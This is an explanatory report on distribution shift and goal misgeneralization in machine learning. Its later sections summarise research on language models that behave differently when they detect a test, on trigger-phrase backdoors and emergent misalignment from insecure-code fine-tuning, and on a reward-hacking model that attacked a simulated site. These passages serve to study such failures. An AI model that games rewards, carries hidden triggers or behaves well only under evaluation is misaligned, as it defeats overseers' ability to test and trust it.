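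The explanation assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. Miller and colleagues prove a theorem about linear classifiers under a similar assumption, that the direction of the shift is random and independent of how the classifiers were built. They note that an adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a shift that destroys the line. A shift could also destroy the line by accident if it changed a feature that some classifiers rely on and others ignore.

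### Where the line fails

For the tumor slides, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar hospitals and its accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Models with equal test scores can therefore behave very differently after even an ordinary shift, in this case one caused largely by differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue.

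The relation can also reverse, with models that have higher familiar accuracy doing worse after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal with satellite images. They made the region of each image a misleading clue to its label, replaced labels at random with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher familiar accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Without the wrong labels, the usual positive relation returned, even with the misleading clue still present. The relation was also positive, but weaker, for networks whose training stopped before they had memorized every label.

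Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a theorem about linear classifiers. A classifier can't fit a wrong label using the relevant measurements, so it puts small weights on many irrelevant ones. These weights do little harm on familiar data but can cause errors after a shift. Suppose any positive score means "yes", a correctly classified case scores 2, and the classifier gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant measurements. If a shift moves each of those measurements by 1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 5 and the answer becomes wrong. With only ten such weights, the score would fall by 0.5 and the answer would stay right.

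Collecting more data from the same source can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, familiar accuracy rose with dataset size while shifted accuracy fell. A wrong-label rate of 0.5 is much higher than most developers would accept, so the satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

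A line can also appear because many classifiers give everyone the same answer. Mattioli and colleagues turned rows of US census data into sentences, used language models to convert the sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and trained classifiers on the embeddings to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Across 4,615 configurations, many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of people with that answer, so all of them land on a single spot in the plot, which can inflate R². Suppose half the classifiers are at one spot, and the rest are scattered around a center ten percentage points away on both axes, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in each direction and no relation between their two accuracies. R² is then 0.96, even though familiar accuracy does not predict shifted accuracy among the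 classifiers that work.

Even a genuine line may hide groups of cases for which the relation is reversed. Suppose a model gains ten points on familiar data by relying more on backgrounds. If it gains ten points on 80% of the shifted cases but loses 20 points on the 20% with unusual backgrounds, its overall accuracy on the shifted data still rises by four points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found coherent ones where the line does not hold.

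Miller and colleagues concluded that improving a model's accuracy on familiar data reliably improves its accuracy on shifted data, at least for the shifts where they found a linear relationship between the two. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, presented in 2026, objects that benchmarks with this pattern contain no harmful change in spurious correlations, so they can't show whether a model would stay accurate under one. Both claims can be true, because the linear relationship describes the shifts that researchers collected, and the objection is that those shifts leave out the most dangerous kind.

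### Models trained on the web

The strongest evidence that wider training data help comes from models trained on images and captions from across the web, such as OpenAI's CLIP. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 39 vision-language models, many of them trained this way, with 36 models trained on ImageNet labels. The tests used five shifted versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches. The vision-language models often did better on the shifted images even when their ImageNet accuracy was similar or lower, so a line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy in one group does not fit the other.

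Such models have also raised scores on DomainBed's largest dataset, DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles. Ordinary training reached 41.2% in 2020. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists results of about 62% to 65%, and most of the top entries start from a version of CLIP. They also use larger or newer networks than the 2020 experiments, so the improvement can't be attributed to the web data alone.

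These scores may not measure robustness to new kinds of input. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may already include the test domains. If one in a thousand of a billion web images is a sketch, the model trains on a million sketches, nearly as many images as in ImageNet's whole training set, and sketches are no longer outside the support of the training data. Shi and colleagues likewise note that ImageNet may not count as familiar data for CLIP, whose exact training distribution outsiders don't know. The problem existed on a smaller scale before CLIP. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed for not addressing its networks' pretraining data, which might leak information about the hidden domain.

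A certifier needs to know whether a model recognizes sketches because it generalizes to them or because it has seen a million of them, even though the difference doesn't matter to a user who only needs sketches recognized. If the model has seen a million sketches, good results on them would be evidence about other inputs that are common on the web, but not about a new scanner or a new disease.

Further training doesn't always keep a model above the old line. When Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, the networks became more accurate but landed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are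 all taken from above.

As of mid-2025, training on web-scale data alone had not stopped models from relying on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions built around such correlations, and the best model got 37.9% right, though newer models may do better. Olawale Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, objects to researchers' tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets "guarantees accurate performance in deployment".

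### Forecasts and bounds

An observed regularity supports forecasts for shifts like those researchers measured, but it doesn't limit how far accuracy could drop under other shifts. The three ImageNet test sets show that even a small change can make a forecast wrong. A developer who fitted a line to the set with matched selection rates would predict an average drop of about 12 points on new images. On the set with the highest selection rates, drawn from the same pool of photographs, accuracy rose by two points, so the forecast would be about 14 points too low. Underestimating accuracy is the safer error, but a developer who fitted the line to the second set and used it to predict results on the first would overestimate accuracy by the same amount.

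Gardner and colleagues limit their conclusions to shifts that resemble those in TableShift. Its 15 shifts are not a random sample of the shifts that models encounter in use. They chose tasks on which performance dropped under shift, which makes shifts look more harmful than they usually are. They could also use only public data with known answers, which may exclude the rare shifts that do the most damage.

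The line is most useful to someone who already has labeled cases from deployment. A hospital could test twenty existing models on its own labeled slides and plot the results against the models' accuracy on the familiar data. If the points lie close to a line, the hospital can use another model's accuracy on the familiar data to forecast how it would do on the hospital's slides, provided the model is of the same kind. If the points scatter, as they did for the tumor slides, the hospital has to test each new model on its own slides. Even a close fit would apply only to the patients and equipment that produced the labeled slides, and a model trained on different data might not follow it.

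## Goals that fit the training data and fail in deployment

Models that score equally well on familiar data can perform very differently at a new hospital, as the tumor-slide models did. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls the general problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently under stress tests, which change the inputs in ways that deployment might, yet developers often treat them as interchangeable. Two such models sometimes differ only in the random seed that set their starting values.

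Suppose two thermometers always agree in the training data. A model can rely on either one, or on any mixture, with the same held-out error. If one breaks in deployment, the model's error depends on how much it relied on that one, and more data from the same source would not have settled how much that was.

In an underspecified pipeline, some of the possible models would work well in deployment, but developers can't identify them from the held-out score. Giving the model the wrong task is a different problem. For example, the original Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and any well-trained model with the same inputs and labels would probably have done so too. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behavior in deployment can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with poor data and mismatched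 tasks.

For a model that chooses actions, training can leave open what the model will try to achieve.

### What counts as a misgeneralized goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Pursuing a proxy goal earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal on the training data, but the two goals differ elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

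Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new setting, and the pursuit of some goal explains its path better than a mechanical rule does. To check the second condition, they compute two probabilities for the path. One is the average, over many possible goals, of the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. The other is the average over simple rules for reacting to whatever is directly ahead.

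Langosco and colleagues tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was 7%. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it's hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the goals.

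*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that applies to any learning system. The model's behavior in the new setting must fit some other goal and not the intended one, and the model must still be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task. The second condition excludes an agent that competently does the wrong thing because it can no longer do the right one, which Shah and colleagues would call a loss of skill. Neither definition requires the model to contain an explicit representation of its goal.

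An example from Shah and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. An agent in a three-dimensional world earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the correct order. In training, an expert bot often showed the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though it received the penalties as inputs.

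*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that reducing failures of skill can worsen failures caused by a wrong goal. If an agent plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and then scoring them, better predictions reduce failures of skill. But if the scoring is wrong, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

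A badly specified reward is a separate problem. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and the agent earned an excellent score by circling endlessly through the same targets instead of finishing the race. The fault there was in the reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a correct reward. In practice, the two problems can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have included too few harmful requests to distinguish "be informative" from "be informative when it's harmless". But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

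### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in CoinRun, an arcade-style game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

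The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents ran into the coin somewhat more often than that. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment over 1,000 episodes, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The coin therefore had little or perhaps no influence on what the agents did.

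The goals "run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going through it every time. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic's estimates for 950 images hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Two parts of the same agent, trained on the same correct reward, had learned different proxies for the coin.

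In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more random levels reduced them further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then went for the coin wherever it was. In both cases, limited variation in the coin's position made a large difference, even though neither training set was representative of the test levels, where every coin was placed at random.

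Other tasks required more varied training data. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the choice was a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to follow shape.

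The same failure can occur without a game or any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of simple sums, each with exactly two unknown variables. In each example, the model asked for the values of both variables before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had responded. The prompt instructed the model to give the value once all the variables were known, but because the model asked something first in all ten examples, they also fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

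### How rare cases hide a proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) modeled these experiments mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is any situation the agent might face, and the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1. On most training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than some amount C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

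Consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it can lose more than β × C. For example, suppose that α is 0.001, β is 0.9, and the policy loses the full 1 on every distinguishing level:

training loss = 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

deployment loss = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

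Training never reaches the exact optimum. If a developer accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best possible training reward, the policy that pursues only the proxy passes easily. The first theorem generalizes this example, showing that whenever α is no larger than the developer's tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy in deployment and loses more than βC there. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely that is.

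The density ratio cap from the earlier certificates gives the same figure. Distinguishing levels are 900 times as frequent in deployment as in training, so if nothing else changes, W is 900 and the bound is 900 × 0.001 = 0.9. This proxy is the worst case the bound allows, because all of its errors fall on the levels that become more common.

A held-out sample of 10,000 training levels would contain about ten distinguishing ones. Someone who looked only at the average failure rate of 0.1% might be satisfied, but might notice on examining the ten failures one by one that they all had the same cause. If α is zero, there are no failures to examine.

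Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how large α has to be in three grid-world games. With levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the third game, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

### Training on the levels that go worst

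The proxy persists because ordinary training averages over levels, and rare levels hardly affect the average. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best reward any policy could earn on a level and the reward the agent earns there. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those.

In the example, the proxy policy's regret is 1 on a distinguishing level and 0 elsewhere. The adversary therefore picks only distinguishing levels, which raises the proxy policy's average regret in training from 0.001 to 1.

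The second theorem guarantees that this works if the optimization succeeds. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best on every level, so its worst regret is zero. Any policy within ε of this optimum has regret at most ε on every level, so its average loss is at most ε for every mixture of levels. The guarantee doesn't require a limit on β or knowledge of the proxy.

The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels during training and that the reward is correct on them. A developer may not be able to meet these conditions. For example, a level generator built before 2020 would not have included a pandemic, so the guarantee would not have covered one.

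Practical methods only approximate the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store high-regret levels and replay them, including some that also edit the stored levels to make new ones. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of them led agents to the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest combination worked in all three games at every positive α they tried, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. But it calculated regret by solving each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside small games.

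Without an exact solution, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward on a level, for instance from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward on them by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible reward, and the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When training contained no distinguishing levels, editing could still help, but only if the edits could create some.

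### Asking for help

An agent could also pursue whatever goal it has learned and ask a supervisor for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). The supervisor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent had seen coins only at the end of levels, and could hand over control one step at a time.

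At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This always worked better than never asking. But most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. The detector did better, especially when it worked on the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the detector, and clearly better than asking when unsure, probably because random requests also came early in the level.

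To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The system given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. The agent could earn full reward in training without detecting the coin, so its features apparently didn't represent the coin at all and lacked the information needed to recognize the problem.

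An agent can ask a person which goal is right instead of which action to take. *alignment can improve generalisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a CoinRun agent with two candidate reward functions that both fit the training levels. For each function, the agent shows a person an image that the function rates highly, then asks which image deserves the reward. One answer is enough to choose between the functions, which makes this far more efficient than asking for actions. But it works only if the true goal is among the candidates and the agent has some unlabeled levels on which the candidates disagree.

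### Would representative data solve the problem?

It's tempting to reply that the training data in these experiments were simply unrepresentative, and that a developer who matched α to β would have nothing to fear. The table shows what a proxy costs if it loses 1 on every distinguishing level:

| α | β | Proxy's loss in training | Proxy's loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
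| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The reply is largely right about the last two rows. If α and β are both 0.9, the proxy does so badly in training that the developer will either train it away or see that the agent has failed. If both are 0.001, the proxy may survive training, but its average loss in deployment is as small as the developer measured. Even a small average loss may still be unacceptable if each failure is severe.

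Matching the two shares is also weaker than matching the two distributions. Suppose half the coins are away from the end of the level in both training and deployment, but in training these coins are always on the ground, while in deployment many are on high platforms. An agent could learn to collect coins on the ground and otherwise run right. Each proxy has its own α and β, and a developer can calculate them only for proxies somebody has thought of. A random sample from the deployment distribution avoids this problem because, on average, it contains the distinguishing cases for every proxy in the right proportion. Neyman preferred random sampling to matching on a list of traits for much the same reason.

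So representative data solves the problem, to within the average loss the developer will tolerate, if the developer can sample at random from the deployment distribution and reward each case correctly. For some deployments, nobody can do this before deployment begins.

Training data can miss situations that have not happened yet. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before COVID-19 on the social life of a user, Alice, who always met friends in restaurants. During training, the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same actions. When the pandemic came, the assistant might have kept booking restaurants and even tried to talk Alice out of video calls. Every training set has many features that never vary, such as the absence of a major world war. Developers can vary some of them in simulation, but Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can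 anticipate all the ones that matter.

Other situations arise only because of the agent's own actions. In one of their grid worlds, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this.

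A longer simulation does not always help. In another grid world, an agent kept learning as it chopped trees for reward, and the trees grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cleared the trees from most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. It could not have experienced a bare forest until it was skilled enough to produce one. In versions where trees could not regrow from nothing, they were permanently gone before the agent learned to chop more slowly.

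Finally, no test can include a situation where the model can tell it isn't being tested. This matters for language models that act differently when they suspect a test.

### Goals that training leaves ambiguous

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about such cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. Suppose there is also a new distribution where every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. A training method that does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training may then produce one that pursues the second goal under the new distribution.

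The proof compares two agents. The first pursues the intended goal everywhere, while the second behaves identically under the training distributions but competently pursues the other goal elsewhere. Both are optimal in training, so a method that accepts any optimal agent may return either. This is the two-worlds argument with two agents instead of two sets of correct answers.

A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues makes the ambiguity concrete. An assistant learns Alice's taste by giving each flight a score:

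score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples, she chose a nonstop night flight over flights with one stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices equally well, because her dislike of stops decided them. Now offer the assistant two nonstop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 8. By Alice's weights they score −4 and −11, and by the learned weights 4 and 10. The assistant books the expensive night flight. A hundred more examples in which stops decided the matter wouldn't have helped, but a single choice between two nonstop flights might have.

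Friedl and colleagues apply their result to honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using feedback from a human engineer. Even if the engineer is right about every training example, two policies earn full reward: reporting whether the code is correct, and reporting what the engineer would conclude. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the developers most need the model. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator errs anywhere outside the training distributions, an indifferent training method may produce the second policy. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, the outcome is worse, because every agent that is fully capable by the training reward then imitates the evaluator.

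The theorem's weak point as a prediction is its assumption that the training method is indifferent between solutions that fit the data. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and the favored one may be the intended goal. A developer who relies on this needs evidence about which solutions the method favors, and the training data can't provide it. The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on the model's behavior, so it might not apply to a method that examined the model's internal workings.

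### How strong the evidence is

In 2023 there was little evidence that goal misgeneralization matters in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found only demonstrations, with no cases in deployed systems and no real-world harm. Some of the demonstrations relied on crude differences between training and test, such as a reward that stayed in one place during training and was moved around in testing. Shah and colleagues had noted that many of their examples were built to fail and so are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Their agent that followed a misleading bot is an exception, because its developers had not designed it to show the problem.

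Hadshar also objected that the experiments showed only behavior. An agent that runs right may have the goal of reaching the right-hand side, or just a habit of pressing one button. A wrong goal is also often hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. For example, one system for classifying skin lesions learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. It could have learned the wrong goal of detecting rulers, or it could just have been bad at detecting tumors. Hadshar argued that people are unlikely to deploy a system if its wrong goal also makes it bad at its job.

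Abdel Sadek and colleagues later showed that a partial shift can be enough, because agents still pursued the proxy when a small share of training levels contradicted it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents behave coherently in unfamiliar settings. They trained 108 agents, some to reach one object of a given color and shape and others to reach two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

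Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score how strongly the agent preferred each object. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Random or erratic behavior would have given about 50%. The preferences also depended on training history. Agents still favored features of their first target after training on a second one, and reversing the order of the two targets could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history with good accuracy.

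This is better evidence of goal-like behavior than a single failure in one game, but it also shows that little carries over between settings. Brown and Young's agents generalized mainly by shape, while Langosco and colleagues' agent, offered a yellow gem and a red line, generalized by color. A developer who had studied one kind of agent would therefore have made the wrong prediction about the other.

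Trinh and colleagues' experiment complicates the distinction between goals and skills. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the CoinRun agent was still capable of pursuing the coin, which is debatable if its features don't represent the coin. The agent could run and jump, but it would have had to learn to see the coin. Whether that makes it capable depends on how much retraining counts as "a little". Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing models plan toward goals they represent internally, but they cite signs that the components of such planning exist. For example, the chess program AlphaZero learned human concepts, such as king safety, that nobody had taught it.

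None of these later studies measures how often goals misgeneralize in deployed systems. But a certifier bounding a failure rate doesn't need to know whether an agent has a goal or a habit, since the deployment loss of 0.9 is the same either way. The difference matters when the certifier tries to predict what the agent will do in an untested situation. An agent with a habit of pressing one button will probably fail harmlessly when the controls change, while an agent with a goal may find another way to reach it.

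## Models that can tell tests from deployment

The CoinRun agents' internal features apparently did not detect the coin, so the agents could not react when it moved. A language model may well detect that a test differs from real use, because an invented company name or an odd date can reveal the test. The model's behavior can come to depend on any such cue, even when the tasks are identical.

Suppose that a model fails at a rate g on cases it treats as tests and at a rate b on cases it treats as real. It treats a share t of test cases as tests, and a share u of deployment cases. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

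deployment failure rate − test failure rate = (t − u) × (b − g)

With t = 90%, u = 10%, g = 1% and b = 5%, the failure rate is 1.4% in testing and 4.6% in deployment. A larger held-out sample would only measure the 1.4% more precisely. The gap disappears if the model can't tell the two kinds of case apart (t = u), or if telling them apart doesn't change how often it fails (b = g).

### Identical questions under two labels

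In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models with this weakness. They took multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. Then they wrote sample answers for two conditional policies, which behave differently on different kinds of input. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Every answer begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which one was active.

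In the first stage of training, Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, learned to imitate 1,500 sample answers, made from 375 questions with each combination of policy and label. It then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of which name the model used.

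The model came to answer as Alice practically every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 it had scored before any of this training. Under label B, on the same questions, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead produced the mirror image. The effect survived several changes to the setup:

| Model | What separates the two kinds of question | Accuracy on the kind used in reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the other kind |
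|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Label | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Label | 0.46 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, with wrong answers in place of refusals | Label | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.40 → 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No label, but questions from two different benchmarks | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.37 → 0 |

A short calculation explains the collapse. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. Let R be the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight is proportional to e^η_i, where η_i is an adjustable score, and training changes that score at the rate

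w_i × (r_i − R)

If Alice and Bob have equal weights, and Alice earns 1 under label A while Bob earns 0, then R is 0.5. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.25 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula doesn't include behavior under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest training reward eventually loses all its weight.

Ties are more worrying for a certifier. Suppose one policy behaves well everywhere, a second, conditional policy behaves well only on the training tasks, and both earn full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that whichever starts with more weight pulls further ahead, but leave open whether it takes over completely. It does in their equations, because the changes in the scores always add up to zero. As the scores of lower-reward policies fall without limit, the score of some full-reward policy must rise without limit, and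 only the leader's can. A conditional policy that starts with 40% of the weight will therefore displace a well-behaved one that starts with 20%, if the remaining 40% belongs to a policy that earns less. If the first two starting weights were swapped, the well-behaved policy would win.

In their theorem, Friedl and colleagues assumed a training method that doesn't favor any of the solutions that fit the data equally well. The method here favors some of them, depending on what the model learned earlier, and a held-out sample of training tasks can't reveal which. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the equations describe it only roughly.

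### When every new case has a new date

A developer might hope to close the gap by regularly retraining on recent deployment cases. Barzdukas and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the labels with years from 2024 to 2027. They built three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The starting model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time.

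Reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025 moved the model to the 2025 policy (81%), which still refused questions from 2026 and 2027. Training on 2026 questions then moved it to the 2026 policy (96%). Each round fixed the year it covered but did not improve later years, and accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

That last result was inevitable, because all three policies refused questions from 2027 and training could only choose among them. Barzdukas and colleagues say that they built these failures in, that the setups are small and artificial, and that natural failures may look quite different. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still fail later in this way, but they don't measure how often that happens.

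Years are still an apt choice because every future case has a later date than every training case, so a model that can read the date always receives at least one input outside the support of its training data. A certifier who compared only the questions would find no shift. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing signs of the date from prompts, which is easy when the sign is a label but much harder when it is a news story or a software version.

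### Narrow data with broad effects

Conditions like these can also arise without anyone writing them into the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model never did. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the effect disappeared, although the model was still learning to write insecure code.

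Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know it would have found nothing wrong.

In a follow-up, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, as in the first film, it adopted the character's murderous goals from that film. The model had learned both the condition and the bad behavior by generalizing from harmless examples. This is closer to a natural failure than the refusals that Barzdukas and colleagues installed, though Betley's team chose the data to provoke it.

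Anthropic reports a related effect in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn its reward). In a simulated exercise, this version attacked a copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did.

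Given these results, a developer who checks that coding examples represent the coding requests users will send can't assume that answers about history or medicine will be unaffected. The coding examples can change those answers, and whether they do may depend on details of context that a comparison of subjects would miss.

### How often models suspect a test

Developers publish measurements of evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview found that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. The model also made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. The rate of such comments is therefore an unreliable measure of evaluation awareness,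 though Anthropic reported that it was "significantly higher" in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 relies on readings of the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

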